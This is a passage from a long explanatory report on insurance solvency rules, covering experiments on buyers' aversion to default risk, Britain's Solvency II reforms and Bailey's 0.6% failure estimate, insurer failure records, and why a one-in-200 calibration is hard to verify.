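| Zimmer and colleagues | Same participants | 3% | 46% |

With money at stake, the median discount for a 1% risk was about a third of what the surveys had found, but still nine times what expected utility theory predicts. The average price fell further than the median, by 25%, from €92 to €69. The weighting function above would predict an 18% discount for this experiment, between the median and average discounts. Real money may not be the only reason the median was smaller than in the surveys. The stakes were also much lower than the value of a house, and the risk of loss was ten times as high. All four policies also appeared on one screen, which drew attention to the only difference between them.

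*Is default risk acceptable when purchasing insurance?* (Zimmer, Schade and Gründl, 2009) reports three experiments with household insurance in which a considerable share of participants refused any policy that might not pay, even as a gift. Others demanded large discounts. Responses did not differ systematically when the researchers described the risk in words rather than numbers, or attributed it to insolvency rather than the insurer's way of settling claims. The researchers concluded that people buy insurance for peace of mind. In the real-money test, however, only six of the 168 participants who wanted insurance insisted on a policy with no risk of non-payment, and 77% would buy at every level of risk.

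The discount also depends on how much of a claim might go unpaid. Wakker and colleagues asked 57 MBA students to value two imperfect fire policies, one with a 99% chance of paying the whole claim and one that was certain to pay 99% of it. The students would pay half the normal price for the first and 95% of it for the second. An insolvent insurer often pays part of each claim, and a guarantee scheme that covers 90% of a claim limits the policyholder's loss to the other 10%. The experiments with all-or-nothing payment therefore probably overstate how much people would dislike a policy with this protection from an insurer with a 0.5% chance of ruin.

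### A model in which zero is best

Zimmer and colleagues used their results to calculate the default risk that would maximise an insurer's value to its shareholders. Earlier theoretical models had lacked data on what customers would pay. Their imaginary insurer has no competitors and can sell theft policies to the 181 participants. With no risk of default, it sells 40 policies at €131 each and is worth €3,785 to its shareholders. With a 1% risk, it sells 36 at €110 each and is worth €2,659. It is worth less still at 2% and 3%, so zero risk is the best of the four choices. Zimmer and colleagues note that Rees and others reached the same conclusion in 1999 for fully informed customers who follow expected utility theory.

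This appears to contradict the cost-minimising formula, which never gives a probability of zero. Zero is best here mainly because safety costs the imaginary insurer almost nothing. It charges more than three times the expected claim of €40, so its premiums, with interest, could pay for seven thefts in a year when it expects two, and it needs hardly any other capital. Zimmer and colleagues also tried a version in which premiums only equalled expected claims and the insurer had to pay for much more protection. Zero was still best, but they compared it only with 1%, 2% and 3%, so the result cannot help a regulator choose between 0.5% and 0.1%. They acknowledge that a real insurer cannot afford a probability of exactly zero, and assume customers would treat a probability very close to zero as zero.

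The model also assumes that customers know the exact probability of default. If they did, insurers would have a strong commercial reason to be safe and would need less regulation. Real customers are far from knowing it. In a preliminary study, Zimmer and colleagues showed people Standard & Poor's description of a BBB-rated insurer, whose annual default probability the researchers put at 0.3%. People's average estimate was 8%, although the median was 1%. The model therefore supports telling customers about insurers' finances, as Zimmer and colleagues recommend, more than it supports any particular legal minimum.

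Disclosing the risk of insolvency can deter people from buying insurance they need. When the risk of non-payment was 3%, half the participants would not pay a premium even as high as the expected cost of their claims. A household that cancels its fire insurance after reading about a tiny risk of insolvency faces a much larger risk of having to cover fire damage itself.

### Whether regulators should follow buyers

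Following these preferences would make the standard much stricter. If people demand a 9% discount for a 1% risk, they treat an unpaid claim as nine times as bad as its expected cost. Multiplying L by nine in the illustrative example lowers the best probability of insolvency from one in 200 to one in 1,800 and raises capital from €106 million to €150 million, which would cost an extra €2.6 million a year. With the 29% discount from the first survey, the best probability is one in 5,800 and capital rises to €173 million, which would cost an extra €4 million a year. The real change would probably be smaller, because much of L, such as the cost of winding up a company, doesn't depend on how customers perceive small probabilities.

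Part of the aversion to insurance that might not pay is reasonable. Wakker and colleagues derived their prediction of a 1% discount for losses that are not ruinous. A family whose entire wealth is its house should demand a larger discount, because a single unpaid claim would ruin it. Peace of mind also has value, even when people slightly misjudge the probabilities. Since customers pay for the insurer's capital through their premiums, a regulator needs some reason to overrule them if they want more safety than an economist would recommend.

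But much of what people pay for in these experiments is a promise of zero default risk, which no regulator can deliver. Wakker and colleagues observe that insurers rarely mention their own risk of default and that customers treat very safe promises as certain. Customers who already assume their insurer will pay would gain no peace of mind if its probability of ruin fell from 0.5% to 0.05%, and those who know the probability might still object to 0.05%. The case for spending €46 million of capital on such a change has to rest mainly on the failures it prevents.

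A guarantee scheme addresses the reasonable part of the aversion more directly. It protects the family from ruin however likely the insurer is to fail, and the MBA students' answers suggest that people mind a small certain loss much less than a small chance of losing everything. The probability of failure still matters under a good scheme, because surviving insurers must pay for each collapse.

### When accepting failure makes sense

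The case for accepting failures depends on facts about insurance that may not hold elsewhere, or even for every insurer. One is that the loss from a failure has a limit. In the formula, the best probability approaches zero as L grows, and if L has no limit, the formula gives no tolerable probability. Policies usually cap what an insurer will pay, and people can at least begin to estimate the cost of winding it up, so they can compare the loss with the cost of capital.

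Compensation must also reach the victims in time and cover what matters to them. A motorist with a dented car can wait a few months for a payment, but a pensioner who lives on an annuity cannot. The PRA specifically mentions the harm that delayed annuity payments could cause. Limits on who is eligible and how much they can receive leave some losses with policyholders, so L is larger for insurers whose customers the scheme does not fully cover.

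Someone also has to take over the failed insurer's business, or run it off. Money cannot replace cover that a company needs to operate if no other insurer sells it. In the UK, the *Government's response to the consultation on introducing an Insurer Resolution Regime* therefore says that special powers are needed for cases that include insurers with niche products that customers cannot easily replace. The PRA has also required insurers to plan an exit while they can still pay everyone. Insurers covered by the rule had to analyse such an exit by 30 June 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *The PRA's 2026 insurance supervision priorities* (2026). Such a plan is most useful when an insurer declines slowly and least useful after a sudden catastrophe.

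Protecting policyholders is harder if many insurers fail together, because the survivors may be unable to take over so many policies or pay the levies. The PRA considers insurers less prone to contagion than banks because their customers cannot usually all withdraw their money at once, but the government's proposed powers also cover the failure of several insurers at once or of a single systemic one.

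Even if only a minority of failures are joint, they raise the average cost of a failure and so lower the probability of failure that a regulator should tolerate. Suppose an isolated failure costs €240 million, as in the illustrative example, but one failure in five happens during a crisis and costs ten times as much. The average loss is then €672 million, and the best probability of ruin falls from one in 200 to one in 560.

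## The British decision to accept a higher probability of failure

In February 2023 the governor of the Bank of England gave British MPs an estimate that the government's planned changes to Solvency II would raise a life insurer's annual probability of failure from 0.5% to 0.6%. The government went ahead. British law still requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200 year, because the reform kept the SCR's 99.5% confidence level. The estimated increase comes from a change in how insurers value their obligations to policyholders.

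Britain kept Solvency II when it left the European Union, and the Treasury announced a review in June 2020. The main dispute was over two rules that matter most to companies selling annuities. The PRA, part of the Bank of England, wanted to loosen the risk margin and tighten the matching adjustment. The government eventually chose to loosen the risk margin without tightening the matching adjustment.

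### A smaller risk margin

The risk margin is the amount that insurers add to expected claims in their technical provisions. A company that takes over a failed insurer's policies must hold capital against them until the last one ends, and its owners will want a return on that capital. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Insurance and Reinsurance Undertakings (Prudential Requirements) (Risk Margin)* (2023) describes the calculation, which amounts to

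risk margin = c × Σ SCR(t) / (1 + r)^(t+1)

SCR(t) is the capital that the remaining policies will require t years from now, r is the interest rate and c is the yearly cost of capital. The reform cut c from 6% to 4%. For life insurance, it also multiplies each SCR(t) by 0.9ᵗ, or by 0.25 once 0.9ᵗ falls below 0.25. Capital that the policies will require in ten years therefore counts at 35% of its full amount.

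Take an insurer whose SCR is £100 million today and will fall in a straight line to zero over 30 years:

| Interest rate | Old risk margin, £ million | New risk margin, £ million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84 | 28 |
| 4% | 64 | 23 |

The cut is about two-thirds, in line with the 65% that the Treasury intended for long-term life business. The new margin also moves less when interest rates change, which addresses a common complaint about the old one. British life insurers' total risk margin fell from over £32 billion at the end of 2021 to £22 billion six months later, after interest rates had risen.

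Suppose this insurer expects to pay claims worth £1,000 million and interest rates are 1%. It needed assets of £1,184 million under the old rule to cover those claims, the margin and its SCR, and needs £1,128 million under the new one. It owes its customers the same pensions and meets the same 99.5% standard with £56 million less, which it may invest or pay to its shareholders.

### Counting tomorrow's returns today

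The matching adjustment lets an insurer count some of the returns it expects from its investments as capital now, provided the income from those investments closely matches the payments it has promised. *Solvency II*, a speech by the head of the PRA (Woods, 2022), explains why the PRA supports this in principle. An insurer that receives enough income when pensions are due does not have to sell assets in a falling market to pay them.

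Woods compared two bonds with the same credit rating, one paying 2% a year and the other 5%. The rules subtract the 1% that a risk-free investment pays, and another 0.5%, called the fundamental spread, to allow for possible losses on the bond. The insurer may treat the rest as safe, which is 0.5% a year on the first bond and 3.5% on the second. But investors presumably have a reason to demand 5% from the second borrower, and part of it may be risk that the rating doesn't reflect.

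The insurer gets the benefit by discounting its promises at a higher rate. To pay £100 million in ten years, it would set aside £90.5 million at the risk-free rate, £86.2 million if it backed the promise with the 2% bond, or £64.4 million if it used the 5% bond. Buying the riskier-looking 5% bond therefore immediately creates about £26 million of capital, six times as much as buying the 2% bond.

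Across the industry, the matching adjustment supplied about £80 billion of benefit, while life insurers' total capital was about £112 billion. For more than 20% of BBB investments, the benefit exceeded a reasonable estimate of the one-in-200 capital requirement, so insurers could create capital by taking more risk. A 100-year bond from a Latin American country was among the assets that produced the most benefit.

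Some people thought this was harmless because insurers still had to hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200 year. Woods replied that they were confusing capital requirements with capital resources. A strict requirement offers no protection if an insurer meets it with capital that does not really exist.

A hypothetical insurer has an SCR of £100 million and reported capital of £120 million, of which £80 million comes from the matching adjustment. If losses are normally distributed, it appears to have a one-in-1,000 chance of ruin within the year. If half the expected returns never arrive, its true capital is £80 million and the chance is about one in 50. The error is in the valuation of the insurer's promises, and it can occur even when the insurer follows the 99.5% rule and calculates the SCR correctly. The SCR was not designed to correct this error because it covers only shocks within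 a year.

Woods had three worries about the fundamental spread. It relied on past losses, which may not be a guide to future ones, it used the record of corporate and government bonds even for different assets, such as commercial property loans, and it barely changed when falling market prices signalled trouble ahead. The PRA's *Solvency II review matching adjustment and reforms to the Fundamental Spread* proposed an extra allowance equivalent to at least 35% of credit spreads (the return above the risk-free rate). For Woods's two bonds, 35% of the spread is 0.35 and 1.4 percentage points respectively, so an insurer could no longer treat nearly all of the higher return as free of risk.

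Woods expected his full package to release 10% to 15% of life insurers' capital under the economic conditions of 2020 and 2021, so the PRA was not defending the existing level of safety.

### Why the government refused

In HM Treasury's *Review of Solvency II* (November 2022), the government accepted the cut in the risk margin but rejected the PRA's reform of the fundamental spread. Instead, it made that spread vary with finer steps in credit ratings, such as between AA and AA−. It also allowed assets with "highly predictable" payments, not only fixed ones, to qualify for the matching adjustment.

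Insurers had argued that the existing allowance was already about 2.5 times the historical average rate of defaults. They said that temporary price falls do not hurt them because they hold bonds to maturity, so an allowance tied to market prices would make their balance sheets needlessly volatile. They also warned of more expensive annuities and less investment in infrastructure. The actuaries' professional body, the IFoA (2022), shared the concern about volatility. The government agreed, and expected its package to let insurers invest tens of billions of pounds in long-term productive assets.

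Volatility is a fair objection to the PRA's method, but it does not answer Woods's main concern. An insurer that holds a bond to maturity can ignore changes in its price but not a default, and a multiple of past corporate defaults is weak evidence about assets with little history. The government also pointed out that policyholders would still be protected by a one-in-200 capital requirement, the argument Woods had tried to rebut four months earlier.

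The PRA did gain the power to publish individual insurers' stress-test results and to require a senior manager at each company to attest that the fundamental spread was sufficient. Insurers could choose to apply a higher spread. The government promised to review the calibration after five years.

### A number for MPs

The regulator had not planned to give a probability. At the January 2023 hearing transcribed in the Treasury Committee's *Bank of England Financial Stability Reports* (2023), the committee's chair, Harriett Baldwin, asked how much riskier insurers would become. Woods thought it unwise to give a precise number and called the increase material but not huge. The governor, Andrew Bailey, described the choice of how much risk to guard against as a subjective judgement, and reminded MPs that an annuity provider, Equitable Life, had previously failed its customers. Another committee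 member, Rushanara Ali, asked for a more calculated answer.

Bailey replied on 22 February in *Correspondence from the Governor of the Bank of England* (2023), which the committee published on 6 March. *Government not as worried about increased risk of insurer collapse* (Simons, 2023) quotes the letter's main figures. The life insurers' risk margin would shrink from £22 billion to about £8 billion by 2032, once transitional rules had expired. Releasing this £14 billion, equal to 14% of their own funds, would probably add about 0.1 percentage points to their annual probability of failure. The PRA's preferred reforms would have caused less than half of that increase, so even the regulator's package implied a probability slightly above 0.5%.

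The letter's estimate applied to a company that only just met the minimum standard, while most hold far more capital. Bailey also wrote that translating a release of capital into a probability was challenging. Turning that probability into a cost for the compensation scheme or the public had "further challenges", according to Insurance Business' *Insurer failure more likely under revised capital rules warns BoE*.

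Woods explained the method to MPs on 7 March, in the hearing transcribed as the Treasury Committee's *The work of the Prudential Regulation Authority* (2023). His staff had averaged two estimates, one from credit ratings and the other from an options-pricing model, which typically treats a company as having failed when its assets are worth less than its debts. He said the result could be estimated only very broadly.

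A simple calculation supports his caution. If an insurer that just meets its SCR loses 14% of its capital, its annual probability of ruin rises from 0.5% to 1.3% if losses are normally distributed, or to about 0.8% if they follow the Student t distribution used earlier. The comparison is crude, since the PRA may have defined failure differently and the released money came from a margin on top of the SCR. But the true increase could plausibly be several times the 0.1 percentage points quoted to MPs.

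Even on the official figure, a pensioner faces a 14% chance that their insurer will fail over 25 years, up from 11.8%. Woods acknowledged that people could describe the change in annual risk either as a 20% increase or as a move between two small numbers. City A.M.'s editorial *Sniffy frustrations at Solvency II reforms betray Bank’s out-of-touch approach* took the second view and argued that reducing risk should not be a regulator's only concern.

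Woods was more worried about the matching adjustment than about the move from 99.5% to 99.4%. The calculation behind both percentages depends on the adjustment, so if it is too generous, both are wrong.

Baldwin asked whether Woods felt strongly enough to resign, and he said no. He did not urge MPs to vote against the changes either. Julia Black, an external member of the committee that oversees the PRA, agreed that the result was not safe enough in the PRA's view, but said the government was entitled to accept more risk in return for investment. The regulator's job was to give technical advice and then carry out whatever the government and Parliament decided.

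### How the change became law

The Treasury made the risk margin regulations on 7 December 2023, laid them before Parliament the next day and brought them into force on 31 December, according to the PRA's *Solvency II review considerations for year end 2023*. The Treasury used the negative procedure, under which regulations take effect unless Parliament objects, so MPs had been given the probability as a number but did not have to vote on it. The matching adjustment changes followed on 30 June 2024 and the remaining reforms on 31 December 2024, according to Forvis Mazars' *Insurance Week of Webinars* (2023).

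In its memorandum to Parliament, HM Treasury wrote that the risk margin reform should not materially affect policyholders' protection, and again cited the one-in-200 requirement. The memorandum did not include the 0.6% figure, which was in the separate impact assessment. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that checks the evidence behind new regulations, reviewed that assessment in *Solvency II Reform* (2023).

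The RPC praised the assessment's openness about the higher risk but rated it "not fit for purpose" because the evidence for the savings to business was weak. The Treasury had put those savings at about £395 million a year, relying heavily on a KPMG study that the insurers' trade association had commissioned. Neither the assessment nor the study explained how KPMG had reached crucial figures.

Raising every life insurer's probability of failure by 0.1 percentage points increases the expected yearly loss by 0.1% of what it would cost if they all failed. If the £395 million estimate were right, the reform would look worthwhile unless that combined cost exceeded £395 billion. But part of the saving came from extra investment income whose safety the PRA doubted, and part may only move money from one group to another. If the real gain to society were a tenth as large, the threshold would fall to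 about £40 billion. The government's case therefore depended more on the disputed benefits than on whether the probability of failure was 0.5% or 0.6%.

### Early results

The PRA tested 11 large life insurers in 2025 against a deep global recession, and all stayed above their minimum capital requirements (Reuters, 2025). XPS Group, a pensions consultancy, puts the severity at roughly one in 100. Total capital fell from 185% of the SCR to 154%.

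This is reassuring about those companies, but it hardly tests Bailey's estimate, which concerned an insurer at 100%. The ratios also count the matching adjustment as capital, so they would look healthy even if Woods's fears were justified. The rating agency Fitch considers the sector well capitalised, but warned that a real crisis could spread between companies more than the test assumed (Musselwhite, 2025, *PRA's LIST 2025 reinforces Fitch's view*).

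Insurers pledged to invest £100 billion in British productive assets over ten years, and Professional Pensions' *Insurers invest £22.8bn towards UK productive assets since 2024 pledge* (2026) reports that they had reached £22.8 billion. That is on schedule, but nobody knows how much they would have invested under the old rules. Actuarial Post's *Industry making strong progress on £100 bn growth pledge* gives £11.5 billion for 2025, the first full year after the reforms. If the £22.8 billion covers only 2024 and 2025, insurers invested £11.3 billion in 2024, nearly as much as in 2025.

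## How often insurers fail, and whether one in 200 can be checked

Andrew Bailey told MPs to expect an annual probability of failure of 0.6% instead of 0.5%. That means one extra failure a year among 1,000 insurers that only just meet their capital requirement. Nobody is likely to notice the difference in the record, because failures are few, most insurers hold far more capital than the law requires, and supervisors usually step in before an insurer's capital runs out.

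### The European record

EIOPA has kept a database of troubled insurers since 2014. Its *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2021) covers 219 cases in 31 countries between 1999 and 2020. An insurer counts as a near miss if it needed its supervisor's intervention to survive in its existing form, but recovered without outside money or losses to policyholders. It counts as a failure once it is no longer viable and has no reasonable prospect of recovering. An insurer that the authorities rescue and return to the market is still a failure if the rescue used public money or cost policyholders anything.

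Policyholders lost something in 30% of the cases in which the authorities had to wind up or restructure the insurer. Taxpayers or guarantee schemes put money into 33% of the failures. In nearly half of those, they put in at least 20% of the insurer's total assets. For the made-up insurer at the start, with assets of €100 million, 20% would be €20 million, or twice its capital.

*Discretionary Decisions in Capital Requirements under Solvency II* (Grochola and Schlütter, 2023) puts the number of insurers under the European rules at 2,458 in 2020. Ten cases a year among that many insurers is a rate of 0.4%, which looks close to the 0.5% but may not be a reliable failure rate.

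The match is meaningless because EIOPA first asked each country for its five most economically significant cases and let the national supervisor choose them. A country with 30 failures could therefore report as many as a country with five. The 219 cases also include near misses, and most date from before Solvency II.

The database is more useful for studying causes. The most common cause was a lack of necessary skills, experience or professional qualities among managers or staff, followed by inadequate governance and control. Cases were most frequent around the 2008 financial crisis, particularly among life insurers and companies that sell both life and general insurance. EIOPA (2018) traced the distress of that period to poor investment decisions, links with banks and weak governance.

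### Why ruin should be rarer than 0.5%

EIOPA (2026) collects data from 2,091 individual insurers. If each held exactly its SCR and the calibration were right, about ten would use up their capital in an average year.

Few insurers hold so little capital. SCOR's *Solvency & Reinsurance in Europe* puts the median at 227% of the SCR at the end of 2025. InsuranceNewsNet, citing EIOPA, reports similar medians of 235% for life insurers and 214% for general insurers. EIOPA's *European Insurance Overview 2025* (2025), which uses 2024 data, shows a median above 149% in every country. EIOPA's *Quarterly risk assessment of the EU insurance industry* (2026), published in October, reports that capital positions were broadly unchanged.

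An insurer with 227% of its SCR has a one-in-400-million chance of ruin each year if its losses follow a normal distribution. With the Student t distribution used earlier, the chance is about one in 2,150. The first figure is too low to be credible, because the chance of ruin from fraud alone is higher.

Failures should therefore come mainly from the minority of insurers near the minimum. If 100 of the 2,091 held exactly their SCR and the rest held 227% of it, the expected number of ruins would be 0.5 a year with normally distributed losses and 1.4 with Student t losses, instead of ten.

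Suppose regulators have miscalibrated the formula, and an insurer that holds exactly its SCR really has a 2% chance of ruin. Two of the 100 weakest insurers would then be ruined each year, instead of one every two years. Supervisors would prevent some of these failures by intervening once capital fell below the SCR. Few failures could therefore mean either that the formula is well calibrated or that spare capital and alert supervisors are hiding a poor calibration.

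### Australia's failure ratio

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises banks, insurers and pension funds. According to its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), 99.7% of these institutions met their commitments to customers during the year, down from 100% the year before. APRA calls this share the Performing Entity Ratio. Its Money Protection Ratio, the share of money owed to customers that they did not lose through failures, stayed at 100%.

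APRA licenses roughly 340 banks, insurers and pension trustees, so one failure among them would give 99.7%. APRA's note on the figure describes Integrity Life, an insurer that chose to leave the market. Other insurers had taken over all its policies by April 2025, and its customers lost nothing.

The ratio depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Some pension trustees had paid death benefits late, but this caused no permanent failure. If APRA had counted the delays, the ratio would have been 97.7%, and the apparent failure rate would have risen from 0.3% to 2.3%. APRA said it would exclude such cases in future.

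APRA's corporate plan for 2026–27 lists neither ratio among its performance measures. Its targets are now a "low incidence" of banks and insurers below their minimum capital and "low" losses to customers when an institution leaves the market. Neither target has a number, so they can't be compared with 0.5%. Australian general insurers also held 1.81 times the required capital in March 2026, according to Insurance Business' *APRA reveals general, life, and health insurance results*.

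### How many years of evidence one in 200 needs

Even with perfect records, checking a one-in-200 estimate would take a long time. An event with a one-in-200 chance of happening each year has a 78% chance of not happening in 50 years, so an actuary who has seen no such event in a whole career has learned very little about whether its annual probability is one in 200, one in 100 or one in 1,000.

Watching many insurers at once helps. One insurer observed for one year is a firm-year. If each firm-year carries an independent probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n firm-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still consistent with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

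(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. To show that the probability of failure is no more than 0.5%, a supervisor therefore needs 600 firm-years without a failure. If there is one failure, the supervisor needs about 950 firm-years. The last column below shows how long it would take to gather the evidence from Europe's 2,091 insurers if none failed and the risk of failure were independent across firms.

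| Probability to be demonstrated | Firm-years without failure | Years for 2,091 insurers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 600 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 14 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1,435 |

The four months in the first row would be enough to test only insurers as they are, with a median of 227% of the SCR and a supervisor watching. Testing the calibration itself would require 600 firm-years from insurers that held exactly 100% of the SCR and received no help when they got into trouble, and no supervisor would run that experiment.

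Small differences take much more data to detect than large ones. A supervisor would need about 33,000 firm-years to have an 80% chance of telling a true probability of insolvency of 0.6% from one of 0.5%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Britain's supervisor could assess Bailey's estimate after 33 years if the country had 1,000 independent insurers that all held only the minimum required capital.

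### When insurers share a bad year

Independence is the weakest assumption in this arithmetic. Insurers own similar bonds, cover the same coasts and often use the same models, and the cluster of cases around 2008 suggests that their troubles arrive together. If the failures of any two insurers in the same year have a correlation of ρ, then n insurers provide roughly as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

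effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 insurers and a correlation (ρ) of only 0.01, the effective number of insurers is 91. Adding more insurers cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, or 100.

In an extreme case, each year has a one in 50 chance of a crisis that ruins a quarter of insurers, and no insurer fails in other years. The average probability of failure is then 0.5% a year. A supervisor who watches 1,000 such insurers for 20 years has a 67% chance of seeing no failures. After those 20,000 firm-years without a failure, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of one in 6,700 a year, about 1/33 of the true probability.

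The correlation in this example is about 0.25, so the 1,000 insurers provide only about as much information as four independent ones. The supervisor would need nearly 150 years without a crisis to show that the probability is no more than 0.5%. Having 10,000 insurers instead of 1,000 would hardly shorten the wait, because each year provides only one separate chance for a crisis to happen.

### Extending a curve beyond the data

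Because there are too few bad years on record, actuaries usually fit a curve to data from ordinary years and extend it to the one-in-200 level. Frezal argues that this cannot work. Many insurers merged and replaced their computer systems in the late 1990s, so they had only about 15 years of usable data when he was writing in 2017. Customers' behaviour and the contracts were also changing, so even those data did not all come from the same kind of business.

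Frezal's first argument is an analogy with signal processing. A radio can separate a broadcast from its carrier wave because high and low frequencies are independent of each other. Similarly, he argues, a dozen yearly results describe the frequent, small variations in an insurer's losses but contain no information about events that come once in 200 years. This goes too far, because an insurer can learn something about its exposure to a giant hailstorm from the many small hail claims it receives every summer, though not how often giant hailstorms occur.

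His mathematical argument is stronger. A curve that fits small deviations from the average need not follow the same formula further out, where nobody has observations. Suppose two actuaries agree that an insurer will lose more than €51 million in one year out of ten. One assumes a normal distribution and the other a Student t with three degrees of freedom. The first actuary estimates the one-in-200 loss at €103 million and the second at €183 million. It could take many ordinary years of data to clearly favour either estimate.

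Economic reasoning does not settle which curve to use. Frezal imagines a year in which share prices fall by 50%. Investors might panic and push the fall to 80%, or the authorities might suspend trading and put money into the economy, preventing a fall much beyond 50%. Both outcomes are plausible, and they imply different curves. He concludes that nothing about a one-in-200 estimate is falsifiable, and that regulators would do better to monitor risks qualitatively and state their margins of error.

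Experience can still discredit a stress that is much too mild. CEIOPS lowered its assumed fall in share prices from 40% in the 2006 trial to 32% in its 2008 trial. British share prices fell by 32.8% that year.

One such fall is weak evidence that the stress is too mild, since a one-in-200 event has a 16% chance of happening at least once in any 35 years. Two in 35 years would be hard to explain, with a probability of just over 1%. A regulator can therefore learn that a stress is too mild, though slowly and after heavy losses. If nothing ever exceeds the stress, the regulator can't tell whether it is right or far too severe.

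### Share prices and other inputs

Share prices are among the best documented of insurers' risks, with long records of daily data, yet the standard formula's calibration for them has drawn some of the harshest criticism. *Solvency II Calibrations* (2016) calls it "seriously flawed" and finds that it gives spurious and highly erratic parameter values. The paper predicts that the resulting capital requirements will be inaccurate, biased and unstable over time. It also identifies share prices as the largest component of the standard formula, at about 25% overall.

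Overlapping data are a common source of false precision. An actuary with 35 years of daily prices can calculate a one-year return ending on every trading day, or about 8,750 returns. The worst 0.5% of them are 44 returns, but all 44 could end within the same two months of a single crash. The data contain only 35 separate years, so the estimate may reflect only one of them.

The choice of distribution matters at least as much. When British actuaries fitted several distributions to share prices in 2008, their estimates of the one-in-200 fall ranged from 35% to 75%. An insurer with €150 million of shares would need €52.5 million of capital for that risk under the lowest estimate and €112.5 million under the highest.

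Correlations between risks are even harder to estimate. In 2005 consultants to British insurers put the correlation between market losses and customers cancelling their policies anywhere between 0 and 0.75. If the separate capital requirements for those two risks are €60 million and €80 million, the combined requirement is €100 million with a correlation of 0 and €131 million with a correlation of 0.75.

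Better data and methods would narrow some of these ranges, but they cannot account for a risk that nobody thought to model. For example, AIG's models did not measure the risk that its trading partners would demand collateral, and those demands helped to bring the group down in 2008.

A supervisor could instead leave out the probability and ask whether each insurer would survive a specific scenario, such as a repeat of 2008. Choosing the scenario still takes judgement, but part of the answer can be checked. An insurer that estimated at the end of 2007 how falling share prices would affect it could later redo the estimate using the actual fall and compare the result with its actual losses. This tests how well the insurer estimates its losses from a given shock, but not how often such shocks occur.

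### An interest rate for 2080

Nobody now in charge will find out whether some of the inputs were right, because they concern the distant future. An insurer that owes a pension in 60 years has to discount it to today's value, but bond markets provide reliable interest rates only for shorter periods. CEIOPS's *Solvency II Calibration Paper* (2010) therefore sets a rate towards which interest rates are assumed to move in the very long run. For the euro, the pound and most other currencies, this rate is 4.2%, made up of 2% for inflation and 2.2% for the return on safe bonds after inflation.

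CEIOPS decided that the high inflation of the 20th century did not seem relevant to the future, and used the 2% that most central banks aim for. A consultancy that gave some weight to past inflation had arrived at 2.4%. Iceland's inflation was 12% in 2009, but CEIOPS put the country in the standard group, partly because it expected Iceland to adopt the euro.

In CEIOPS's data from 19 countries, bonds earned an average of 1.7% a year above inflation from 1900 to 2009. A comparison of 12 countries gave −1.1% for the first half of the 20th century and 2.3% for the second. The 2.2% that CEIOPS chose is close to the figure for the second half.

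For example, suppose an insurer must pay €100 million in 60 years, and interest rates are 2% for the first 20 years and then jump to the long-run rate (CEIOPS made the transition gradual).

| Long-run rate | Where it comes from | Amount to set aside today, € million |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | CEIOPS's choice for the euro | 13.0 |
| 3.7% | Same inflation, bond returns since 1900 | 15.7 |
| 3.2% | CEIOPS's choice for Japan and Switzerland | 19.1 |
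| 2.0% | Interest rates never rise | 30.5 |

An insurer that switched from the first row to the second would lose €2.7 million of capital on this one promise, with no change in its investments or customers. As with the British matching adjustment, the error would be in the value of the insurer's obligations, which is the starting point for the 99.5% calculation.

CEIOPS was estimating inflation 70 to 100 years ahead, and it acknowledged that any judgement about whether current differences between countries would last that long was arbitrary. It reasonably wanted a stable rate, because insurers' reported capital would otherwise swing with short-term interest rates. But the years it gave little weight included two world wars and several hyperinflations. Insurers therefore measure their capital on the assumption that the long run will resemble the calmer half of the last century, even though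 the rule is meant to protect policyholders in the worst year out of 200.

### Choices that raise the ratio

Insurers also make choices within the rules. Of the 2,458 insurers in 2020, 56 used a full internal model and 91 a partial one. Insurers can also use options that change the rate at which they discount their promises, such as the matching adjustment and the volatility adjustment, and 651 used at least one. The volatility adjustment raises the discount rate when bond prices fall, which softens the effect on reported capital. Without these options, the average solvency ratio of the insurers that used them would have fallen from 247% to 204%.

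Grochola and Schlütter investigated which insurers use them. They measured how the daily share prices of 49 listed insurers from 15 European countries responded to changes in interest rates, the perceived credit risk of governments, and the stock market. This let them estimate each insurer's risks without relying on its own reports. They then compared these estimates with the choices the insurers disclosed between 2016 and 2020.

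Insurers that investors saw as more exposed to interest rates used the volatility adjustment more, even after allowing for how much life insurance they sold. Insurers that used the matching adjustment were more sensitive to credit risk. The matching adjustment raised solvency ratios by 59 percentage points on average, the largest effect of any option. The volatility adjustment had a significantly larger effect for insurers whose ratios would otherwise have been low.

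Part of this has an innocent explanation. Legislators designed these options for insurers with long-term promises, so one would expect the companies with the most interest-rate risk to use them. The study also covers only listed companies, which are larger than most insurers. Even so, the ratios are not comparable. If an insurer reports 150% and 59 points of that come from the matching adjustment, its ratio without the adjustment would be 91%, in breach of the SCR. An insurer that reports 150% without any adjustment is in a very different position, even though both appear equally far from ruin.

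Insurers can also improve their ratios by buying reinsurance. SCOR, which sells it, calculates that passing €1 million of premiums to a reinsurer can lower an insurer's capital requirement by €325,000. Reinsurance at least moves risk to another company, whereas a higher discount rate leaves the insurer's risk unchanged.

### A common yardstick

A supervisor could accept most of these criticisms and still keep the 99.5% as a common yardstick rather than a forecast. The people who calibrate a fall in share prices and those who calibrate a rise in death rates can then aim for the same severity. The percentages in the old European rules gave them no such target. On this view, the 99.5% can be useful even if it is inaccurate, as long as it is wrong by about the same amount for everyone.

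Errors in the stresses do more harm when they are uneven than when they are uniform. If every stress were 20% too mild, all insurers would be somewhat less safe than the rule intends, and the regulator could correct this by requiring 25% more capital. If only the stress for one type of bond were too mild, insurers would have a reason to buy more of that bond, which would increase their true risk while their solvency ratios stayed the same.

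The evidence suggests that the errors are larger for some insurers than for others. The IAIS's rounding makes some one-in-200 stresses harsher than others, and the options that Grochola and Schlütter studied help some insurers far more than others. The one-in-200 measure is most reliable for comparing insurers with similar business that use the same formula and options. It is much less reliable for comparing an annuity company with a car insurer, or as a public guide to how likely either is to fail.

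### Bad managers and capital

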